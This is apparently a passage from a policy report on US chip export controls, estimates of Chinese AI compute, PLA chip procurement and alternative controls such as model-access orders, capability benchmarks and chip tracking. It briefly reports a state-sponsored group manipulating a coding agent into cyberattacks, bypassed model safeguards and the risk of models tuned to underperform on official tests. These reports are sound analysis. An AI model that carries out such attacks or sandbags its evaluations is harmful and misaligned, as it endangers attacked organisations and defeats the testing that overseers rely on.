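The analysis above assumes that the follower has to make its own discoveries, but it can also read papers, hire staff, and download and distil models, which takes fewer resources than discovering everything itself. The leader's advantage is greatest if it keeps its methods and best models secret, and a chip threshold does not affect whether they stay secret.

Critics of the controls are therefore right that a compute limit cannot keep any particular capability from China for long, but it could still keep China behind, as supporters argue. A military that gets last year's frontier model this year has that model's capabilities but is still a year behind.

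### Where a lead matters in war

A lead is most valuable when each side's AI works directly against the other's, as when attackers and defenders search the same software for flaws. Its value to the defender depends on how fast the defender makes repairs. With a five-month lead, a company that installs repairs within three weeks has time to fix flaws before the attacker catches up, but a warship whose software the navy updates once a year could stay exposed for seven months after that.

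AI models are improving fast enough for those months to matter. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. An attacker 18 months behind would have posed little threat in that test.

But an attacker may be able to avoid the lag in its own country's models by using a foreign one. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had manipulated Anthropic's own coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Because the group was using an American frontier model, chip controls could not have delayed its access to this capability.

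A compute limit can delay a military's use of AI for translation and routine summaries only until the military has a model that does these tasks well enough, because that model will remain adequate. For much of this work, the delay is already over.

Planning falls somewhere between the two. An older model may help a staff produce a workable plan, but the staff also needs that plan before the enemy moves. If both sides rely on AI, the side with the faster and more reliable system could gain an advantage, even if the other side's system is good by last year's standards.

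A military also has to put new models into service quickly enough to benefit from its country's lead in developing them. Many of the PLA's AI requests give suppliers three to six months to deliver, which is about how far Chinese models trail American ones. If American forces take a year longer than the PLA to put a new model into service, Chinese officers will be working with the newer model.

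## Whether a military can be denied the chips it wants

Export controls can make chips scarce in China, but the Chinese government decides who gets them. If the military needs only a small share of the country's computing power, the government can supply it first and leave chatbot companies and shopping websites to absorb the shortage.

Supporters of the controls can reply that the PLA depends on civilian laboratories for its best models. A chip shortage at those laboratories would leave the PLA with worse models, even if every military headquarters had all the hardware it could use.

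### How much computing power China has

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November. The commission calls the gap in compute between the US and China "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). It found that China trails in top-end chipmaking, memory and chipmaking tools, and has nothing to match CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use.

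The commission also says China is trying to evade the controls. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) explains that the PLA wants the chips for "intelligentised warfare", its term for putting AI into weapons, command and logistics. None of this shows that the PLA has too few chips, because the gap the commission reports is between two countries as a whole.

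*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), measures that gap by comparing each side's best chips, using the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei had published. By TPP, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's. If both companies keep to their plans, it will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 even had a lower TPP than the Ascend 910C it was already selling. McGuire thinks Huawei is stuck because the controls on chipmaking tools keep its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, at the 7-nanometre generation.

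Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. McGuire tested this by assuming that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The first figure is double the highest estimate of Huawei's own plans. Huawei's output would still have only about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, and 2 percent in 2027. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output below 4 percent of Nvidia's. David Feith, testifying to Congress in June, cited an estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production for the same year.

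McGuire opposes selling the H200 to China, and his case is stronger if Huawei is weak. But his method probably overstates Huawei's performance, since it relies on advertised speeds. DeepSeek's engineers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100. A more serious limitation is that he compares only what two companies produce each year, which leaves out chips that Chinese companies imported before the rules tightened, got from smugglers, or rent abroad.

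ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, tries to count all of these. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
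| Rented data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. A second ChinaTalk article started from the computing that Chinese companies seem to need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished, but both relied on a lot of guesswork, so the match may be luck. They claim only to be right within an order of magnitude.

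Converting chips to H100 equivalents also hides differences between them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s because their processing is slow. But their fast memory makes them much more useful than that for running trained models, which is mostly what an army would use them for. The figure for Chinese production may be too high, because outsiders have rarely tested whether the chips reach their rated speed.

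Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a much smaller share, estimating that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Its count leaves out smuggled and rented chips, which make up about half of ChinaTalk's total.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each seemed to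 sell, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined figure is closer to the second median because of the way Epoch AI averaged its simulations.

Much depends on how often smugglers get caught. Epoch AI assumes that the public learns of about a quarter of smuggled chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible.

Two cases account for most of the chips known or alleged to have been diverted to China. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China illegally. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List on 23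 November, along with six other entities in Southeast Asia.

Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the difference could be innocent, since customs offices often disagree about goods that pass through a third country.

Renting is the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate and the least certain. It includes clusters in Southeast Asia that cloud companies built largely for Chinese customers such as ByteDance. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs because of the distance. That doubt seems too strong. Chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, so a run inside one Malaysian data centre would be hardly any slower if its engineers were in Beijing.

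The November 2026 rule on remote access should reduce this supply if BIS enforces it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, estimates that the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would double in 2027, from six to twelve, if Washington stopped smuggling, closed off remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. By 2030 the ratio would depend more on Chinese factories. Rhodium expects it to be seventeen if they expand slowly and five if they do well. It thinks the most likely policy is a muddled compromise between strict enforcement and deals with Beijing.

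### The share the PLA would need

The PLA's possible needs look small beside these totals. On the assumptions used earlier, agents for 80,000 staff would take about 10,300 H100s, a million agents running around the clock would take 50,000, and a month-long search of ten years of satellite images would take 10,000. The PLA would need about 70,000 to do all three at once.

By ChinaTalk's estimate, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, so the PLA would need 4 percent of them. If it used only Chinese-made chips, it would need 8 percent of those, or 16 percent if they ran at half their rated speed. Demand would rise in a crisis, but the PLA could also draw on more civilian chips, because China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities in an emergency. In peacetime, the state could tell state-owned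 cloud companies to reserve capacity.

This is an inference from rough estimates, and Beijing has not published any plan to ration AI chips. But even if the PLA needed three times as many chips, and China had only the lowest number in ChinaTalk's range for each domestic source, the government could meet the demand with less than a fifth of the national stock.

The PLA would have little direct use for chips rented abroad. It would probably not put secret data on a server in Malaysia, and the United States could press the operator to cut off access at the start of a war. But a civilian laboratory can train a model there and bring the finished parameters home.

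### When a laboratory's shortage becomes the army's

Priority access to chips helps the PLA less in getting better models. With 100,000 H100s, only 5 or 6 percent of the AI chips in China, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. But requisitioning a laboratory's chips would not give the PLA the laboratory's experiments or its staff's knowledge of which ideas failed. The PLA would do better to wait for the laboratory's model and take that.

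The laboratory's lag would then become the PLA's too. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

Based on the figures from Ho and colleagues, a Chinese laboratory that trains with a sixth of its American rival's compute is between six and seven months behind (0.168 × ln 6 ÷ 0.55 years), and one that trains with a twelfth is about nine months behind. Strict enforcement of the kind Rhodium describes might therefore add two and a half months to the lag of Chinese models, and to that of any PLA system built on them.

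This calculation assumes that the leading laboratory in each country has the same share of its country's chips. It also leaves out what Chinese laboratories learn from American models. The House Committee on Homeland Security concluded that much of the Chinese laboratories' apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from those models, and if so, the real delay would be shorter.

The Chinese government also faces a trade-off between giving the PLA more chips and giving it newer models sooner. Taking 5,000 chips from a laboratory that has 10,000 would double the time its next training run takes, so the PLA would wait longer for the model. Beijing can avoid this delay by taking chips from companies that don't build models, but a general shortage makes those chips harder to find. A cyber unit that needs the newest model may gain more from a well-supplied laboratory than from a few thousand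 chips of its own. For translating documents, the PLA can take the chips and accept the delay, because last year's model is good enough.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

The first detailed evidence on the PLA's chips, from CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022), is now mostly of historical interest. The paper examined 24 public contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi, and found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

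American companies dominated even in the purchase records the PLA chose to publish, though the sample is small and secret purchases may have looked different. Not all the chips were data-centre processors, since Xilinx and Microsemi are best known for chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure, which engineers often use in radars and radios.

CSET's *Silicon Twist* concluded that the United States could do little to keep chips from particular Chinese buyers, and recommended controls based on the technical features of high-end chips. BIS introduced a performance threshold later that year, but applied it to all of China. The report had warned that an embargo on the whole country could alienate allies and damage the American chip industry.

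The PLA kept asking for American chips after the controls began. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests, made between 2023 and 2026, for advanced American-designed hardware. Some were for controlled chips and others for chips the PLA could buy more easily. Units usually wanted the chips on their own premises.

The best-known request, from May 2025, was for sixteen H100s. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which presumably means how aircraft, ships or other objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Running both models at 16 bits per parameter takes about 204 gigabytes of memory, or three H100s. Fine-tuning every parameter of the larger model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, because the software also has to store the adjustments it is making. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes,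 so the laboratory probably planned to train the larger model further on its own data.

With sixteen chips, the PLA laboratory could fine-tune DeepSeek-70B on a billion tokens in less than a day, but training a similar model from scratch would take about thirty years. The laboratory therefore depended on another developer for the model. DeepSeek-70B is presumably the version of R1 that DeepSeek distilled into Meta's Llama, in which case the project relied on American companies for its base model as well as its chips.

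Some units ask to rent computing power instead of buying chips. A July 2024 request for 10 million core-hours required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick treat this as an attempt to reach controlled hardware through an intermediary. The A100 is controlled, but the older V100's total processing performance is below the threshold in export control entry 3A090, so a supplier could have met the requirement with V100s alone.

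PLA-linked units sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to procurement records described in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), an article on the USCC report.

Such requests do not show that the chips were delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from their documents. A unit might repeat a request because the first one failed, or because the first chips it received worked well and it wanted more.

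The evidence on China as a whole has the same problem. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts, investment plans and company disclosures, and found over $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips. The findings, reported in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), cover universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments.

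The sum covers buildings and power systems as well as chips, and includes projects that were only planned. Thousands of Nvidia chips were expected at a site in Gansu province before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they arrived. Some of the other centres were already running restricted chips. The review shows how many places the PLA could look for capacity outside the big internet companies, though it does not show that the PLA uses any of these centres.

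### Telling military buyers from civilian ones

The H200 policy depends on telling these customers apart. IAPS, a Washington think tank, argues in its assessment of the policy that nobody can do so reliably. Its first reason is military-civil fusion, and it thinks the PLA's requests for DeepSeek tools are evidence of this in practice. It also says that American exporters cannot check where a chip is once it is in China, or make sure that Chinese cloud companies screen their customers. Even if exporters could do both, they would not know what a customer was computing.

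IAPS estimated that the January rule would allow about 890,000 H200s into China and raise the country's processing power more than 250 percent above its projected 2026 level. That percentage must use a much smaller baseline than ChinaTalk's total, because 890,000 H100-equivalents would be less than a third of that total. Beijing has let in far fewer chips than IAPS expected, so the policy's effect has been much smaller so far. The argument about separating buyers doesn't depend on how many chips China imports, though, because a PLA laboratory that wants sixteen chips needs only one customer to pass on two servers.

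Intermediaries make it easy for a sanctioned buyer to get chips. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a supercomputing centre in Shandong, on the US Entity List since 2021, awarded a contract to a Tianjin company in June 2026 for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The contract was worth only $22,000, enough for about ten items at their launch prices. Nvidia makes a weaker 5090 for China, and the notice doesn't specify which version the centre ordered. The DGX Spark is on general sale in China, so the supplier could buy one like an ordinary customer, even though American rules bar the centre from having it.

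Universities are harder still to classify. 吳 reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University recently bought H200s and rented computing power despite American sanctions. Its researchers published the DeepShip sonar recordings, but it also teaches thousands of ordinary engineering students, and the same chips could process both coursework and submarine noises. The PLA can also buy a finished system from a university or private company instead of buying chips. CSET found in 2022 that the PLA often did this, and that American restrictions on military users did not easily catch such suppliers.

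The licence conditions may still deter large companies somewhat. Alibaba and ByteDance have a lot to lose if Washington cuts off their chips, so renting thousands of H200s to a known PLA unit would be a foolish risk. A PLA order for 50,000 chips would also be much harder to disguise than an order for sixteen. Separating buyers could therefore work to some extent for the largest military projects, but it will fail for most of the requests in the public record.

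### The PLA's preference for Chinese chips

Beijing wants the PLA to stop needing American chips anyway. Many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require suppliers to use domestic technology. The government has also issued guidance to limit Chinese AI laboratories' use of foreign chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on Chinese chips. Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips.

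These rules partly support Jensen Huang's claim that the PLA would not rely on American chips. (ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive after eleven days.) But hundreds of requests for American hardware are too many to dismiss as lapses.

The two kinds of request may come from different parts of the PLA. Units that buy systems for use in war have the most reason to fear an American cut-off. A research laboratory mostly wants results soon, which favors Nvidia's chips because most AI software runs on them without changes. The H100 request came from a laboratory and fits this explanation, as does the July 2025 request for an H20 server to run a simulation. But a few examples cannot establish a pattern, and some units may have ignored the policy.

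The PLA seems to have moved towards Chinese suppliers since 2020, when CSET could not find any public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. It is unclear how far the rest of the country has moved. TrendForce (2026) expected domestic products to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market this year, while the research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments at 34 percent in the first half. The two firms cover different periods and probably define the market differently, but the figures are still hard to reconcile.

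A PLA laboratory that lost all access to American chips would need some time and money to replace them. If Huawei's 910C does 60 percent of the work of an H100, the laboratory could replace its sixteen H100s with about 27 of them, after its programmers had adapted their software. ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired about 650,000 910Cs, so finding 27 should not be difficult. A civilian laboratory that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for its next frontier model would need about 167,000 910Cs, about a quarter of China's supply.

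## What other kinds of control could reach

The US chip threshold does not cover the modules that guide drones, and a PLA laboratory that wants two servers can probably evade it. The simplest response would be to lower the threshold to cover more of this hardware.

### Lower thresholds

Puri examined this option for civilian harms. He simulated a fraud by email, a disinformation campaign, voice-cloning scams and the mass production of fake nude images, all with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Any of them could have run on ten Nvidia V100s, which fall below the US threshold and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. He also estimated that each of five ordinary jobs needs more compute than any of the campaigns. A threshold low enough to stop the fraud would therefore also stop the ordinary work.

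The comparison is useful, but the conclusion seems too sweeping. Puri models a disinformation campaign as 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter per token, the smallest version takes 50,000 × 50 × 2 × (2 × 10^9) = 10^16 FLOP and the largest takes 6 × 10^17. Two of his five ordinary jobs need much less.

| Job | FLOP |
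|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for a day | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Disinformation campaign (calculated from Puri's inputs) | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a medium-sized object detector | 8 × 10^18 |
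| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |

His policy argument still holds, because a threshold fails when harmful and ordinary jobs overlap. The overlap is even greater for military work. Puri's self-driving car runs the medium-sized YOLOv8 network, which a drone could use to find tanks. The car and the drone would do the same calculation on different pictures, so no threshold can separate them.

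Proposals for international treaties on frontier AI set lower limits than any government has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which give numbers. The strictest, which Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and clusters equivalent to 16 H100s. Even 10^22 FLOP is more than 1,000 times the training compute of the detector in the table.

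Such a treaty would reach headquarters work, since its ban would have covered DeepSeek's V3 and its monitoring would have covered GPT-3. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s would have been right at the limit. But China would have to sign the treaty, and other countries would have to be able to catch China cheating.

Violations get harder to detect as the limit falls. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that satellites can see. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The roughly 500 H100s needed to run a staff assistant for 10,000 officers would be very hard to spot on an army base. Inspectors could still track new chips, because so few factories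 make them, but they would struggle to find undeclared chips that a government already had.

Puri concedes that compute limits help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and drone swarms. He is probably right about surveillance, because analysing a whole city's video takes a data centre. But the drones in a swarm each carry their own small processor, so a limit on powerful chips does not cover them, even though ten thousand drones have a lot of computing power between them.

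### Small chips and the ban on Russia

A government that wants to keep small chips from an army can ban sales to the whole country, as the United States has tried to do with Russia. Since February 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send Russia anything on the Commerce Department's control list, including ordinary electronics, and the department refuses most applications. The rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The European Union, Britain and Japan have similar bans, and the allies rank processors in the top tier of their joint list of goods to keep out of Russian weapons.

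Russia got Nvidia's Orin chips despite the export ban. Nvidia began selling the Orin family only in March 2022, so the modules in captured V2U drones cannot have come from stocks that Russia built up before the ban.

A ban on such small goods leaks. Ten thousand modules at $249 each cost about $2.5 million and would fit in a van. A distributor in a third country can buy them for robots or security cameras and resell them.

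The ban may still have made Russia's drones more expensive. If middlemen tripled the price of a module, each drone would cost about $500 more, which is more than the original price of a Molniya but only 1 percent of the price of a Lancet. The ban may also have limited how many V2Us Russia could build. The captured modules show that some get past the ban, but they don't show that it is useless, because nobody has published an estimate of how many V2Us Russia would have built without it.

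A similar ban on China would affect nearly all the tasks that small models do, from target recognition to sonar, but it would be much harder to enforce. Russia depends on imported processors, whereas Chinese companies such as Rockchip and Horizon Robotics design their own for cameras and cars. China's electronics industry also builds Nvidia's modules into finished products, as it did with the V2U's minicomputer. Nvidia would lose many civilian customers in robotics and manufacturing, and the PLA could switch to a Chinese chip with some work on its software.

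Going after distributors would cost less. Investigators can sometimes trace captured parts to their first buyer by serial number, and BIS can then add that buyer to the Entity List. This is slow, and a smuggler can set up a new company faster than officials can investigate the old one.

### Switching off a model

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two finished models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working legally in the United States. It had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

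A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the requirement on the more specialised model for some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Legal commentators said this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to a running model.

Reports suggest that the government acted because somebody had bypassed the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to find unknown software flaws and write exploits. If so, the order was aimed at cyber operations, the military task that depends most on frontier models. The order also took effect almost at once, whereas a limit on chipmaking tools takes years. It could have interrupted a campaign like the one a Chinese state-sponsored group ran with Anthropic's coding agent in 2025.

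Restricting access also makes distillation harder, which could slow every PLA system built on Chinese laboratories' models, including systems for translation and planning. But a nationality rule only stops users who are honest about who they are or whom the company can identify. The June order had no gaps mainly because Anthropic cut off its American customers too.

The order cut off businesses and governments in US-allied countries from the models without warning, and the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States would deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis was enough to make Europe build Galileo and China build BeiDou.

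An order of this kind works only on a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because no company can switch off the copies of an open-weight model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The US government could forbid American companies to host Kimi K3, but the PLA would keep its copy.

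Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption methods spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The comparison is fair, except that encryption software ran on any computer. Kimi K3's parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, more than the eight H200 chips in a server can hold. Access to hardware therefore still matters a little for the largest open-weight models, though a military needs only two such servers to run one copy.

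### Treating a model's answers as exports

US law already restricts the export of technical information about weapons, whether an engineer emails it or a printer produces it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the same law covers chatbot answers. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, with no tricks, about several categories of military equipment. Each model, in at least one category, gave information that the institute and an outside expert thought the law would probably control. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so they could not tell whether the information was correct.

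Controlling outputs would mainly affect weapons design, such as work on radar, missile guidance or chipmaking. It would do little to restrict the small networks on drones, because the law exempts published information and anyone can download a YOLO detector. It would also rarely affect translation or summaries, since most of the information in them comes from the user.

Just Security treats the developer as the exporter if it also runs the model, which could make the developer liable even when a user tricks the model into answering. Complying would be very difficult because an expert may need hours to decide whether a document is controlled, and the decision depends on the reader's nationality and location, which users can lie about. If developers blocked everything doubtful, they would lose civilian engineers as customers while Chinese developers kept answering. The article therefore recommends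 strict rules only for the most sensitive subjects.

The proposal does not cover open-weight models, which are the ones the PLA most wants. When the PLA runs them on its own network, no American company sees the questions or the answers.

### Testing what a system can do

Some critics would base controls on how AI is used in war. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, writing in The Washington Times (2026), wants the United States to focus controls on very large clusters and on military, surveillance and intelligence uses. BIS has since limited large clusters abroad that serve Chinese companies. Controls on uses are hard to apply because sellers cannot reliably tell military customers from civilian ones.

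Gupta and Reddie offer a way to decide which capabilities matter before asking who the customer is. They define AI weaponization as deliberately using a system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. A system also counts if it can already do these things, whatever its developer intended, or if it makes them much easier for someone else. The definition doesn't depend on the number of FLOP, so a drone's detector could count while a huge model that recommends products would not.

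The definition is hard to apply to small models. Gupta and Reddie exclude systems that need substantial retraining before they are dangerous, such as a crop-monitoring model, but include those that need only "low-resource modifications". The Zhousidun experiment, which retrained a public detector to recognise radars on destroyers, falls somewhere between the two. If that retraining is a low-resource modification, nearly every public detector counts as a weapon, but if it is substantial, the detector is not controlled until somebody has retrained it, and by then a foreign military may already have a copy.

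Gupta and Reddie propose applying the definition through "live" benchmarks, which would run continuously because the hardware a task needs keeps changing. Each benchmark would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. A test of target recognition, for example, might use satellite images and measure how many targets a model finds when the sensors work badly. A cyber test might measure how long a model takes to write a working exploit.

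The tests would cover data, algorithms and compute together. Before getting an export licence for a new kind of chip, a manufacturer would have to let the testers use it. Companies with large private datasets would provide a sample, and researchers would build the best systems they could with the chips and data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, would design the tests, and a secure version of the government's shared computing programme for researchers would host them. If a cluster of mid-range chips proved enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds.

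The approach looks most practical for cyber operations. British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement, and it was a far better guide to the model's danger than the parameter count. The June order against Anthropic also seems to have been a response to a demonstrated ability, although the government published no criteria for it.

Tests of battlefield AI would be much harder to build. A realistic test of a drone's detector needs the kind of battlefield footage that Ukraine keeps to itself. To find out how little hardware a task needs, testers would also have to build an efficient weapon system, and publishing the details would help others build one too. Puri adds that developers could tune a model to do badly on the official test while keeping its harmful abilities, and that regulators would need enough money and skill to keep the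 tests up to date. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could optimise for the benchmarks, and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

The PLA would not submit its systems for testing, so the results could only guide what the United States and its allies sell. If a test showed that a $249 module was enough to guide a strike drone, the Commerce Department would know which chip to control but would still have to keep it from leaking, as Orin modules leaked to Russia.

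### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling by making advanced AI chips easier to trace. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The department could choose among several mechanisms. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists them as inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips themselves.

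In July 2026 lawmakers added the measure and two others aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package in early December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the bill contains the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December.

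A location check by signal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. The delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A smuggler can easily make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but would have to steal its key to make it seem nearer.

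The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, and both sides have an interest in the answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) supports Foster's view. It rates software checks of this kind as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

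Inspections need no new technology and can find large gaps, as Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites did. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare.

Location checks could reduce the supply of smuggled chips, which would affect the largest military computing projects and, more importantly, the civilian laboratories whose models the PLA adopts. The checks would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where they are supposed to be. They also would not show who is using an H200 that Nvidia sold legally to a customer in Shenzhen. They give a warning only after a chip has gone missing, and even then the warning is ambiguous, because a server that stops responding may have reached a PLA laboratory or may have been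 unplugged by its owner.

### Chips that enforce rules

Chips could also be designed not to work in the wrong place or for an unlicensed user. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor that monitors an AI chip and can stop it. The processor might require a fresh licence every few weeks, so that a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. It might block large training runs that lack special permission, or allow the owner to run only approved models.

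One design that Ansari reviews spreads 10,000 locks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 400 million transistors, only half a percent of the H100's 80 billion, but nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of these chips are in use. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already in China would not have the locks, and Chinese manufacturers would have no reason to add them.

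The locks would also make American chips harder to sell. The PLA and Chinese companies already worry that Washington could cut off their supply, and a chip that Washington could switch off remotely would worry them more. Sharing control of the switch among several governments might reassure some buyers, but the United States would have to give up some of its own control.

Even a perfect lock on a chip could not recognise most military uses. Aarne and Petrie point out that malicious intent can rarely be identified from a calculation itself, since a model that searches software for flaws does the same work for attackers and defenders. A chip could enforce a rule against large training runs, which would slow the development of frontier models, but it could not distinguish a language model summarising a company's sales reports from one summarising an army's intelligence. A chip in a drone would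 have trouble detecting that it was controlling an aircraft, let alone whether the aircraft was carrying a parcel or a bomb.

Aarne and Petrie suggest one use for such hardware in weapons. Two countries might agree that a human must approve each attack by their drones, and a tamper-proof processor on board could show the other side that the drone's software followed the rule. They call the idea speculative, partly because each country would have to let the other inspect its weapons closely enough to trust the processor. In a war, either side could also replace the processor with an ordinary one.
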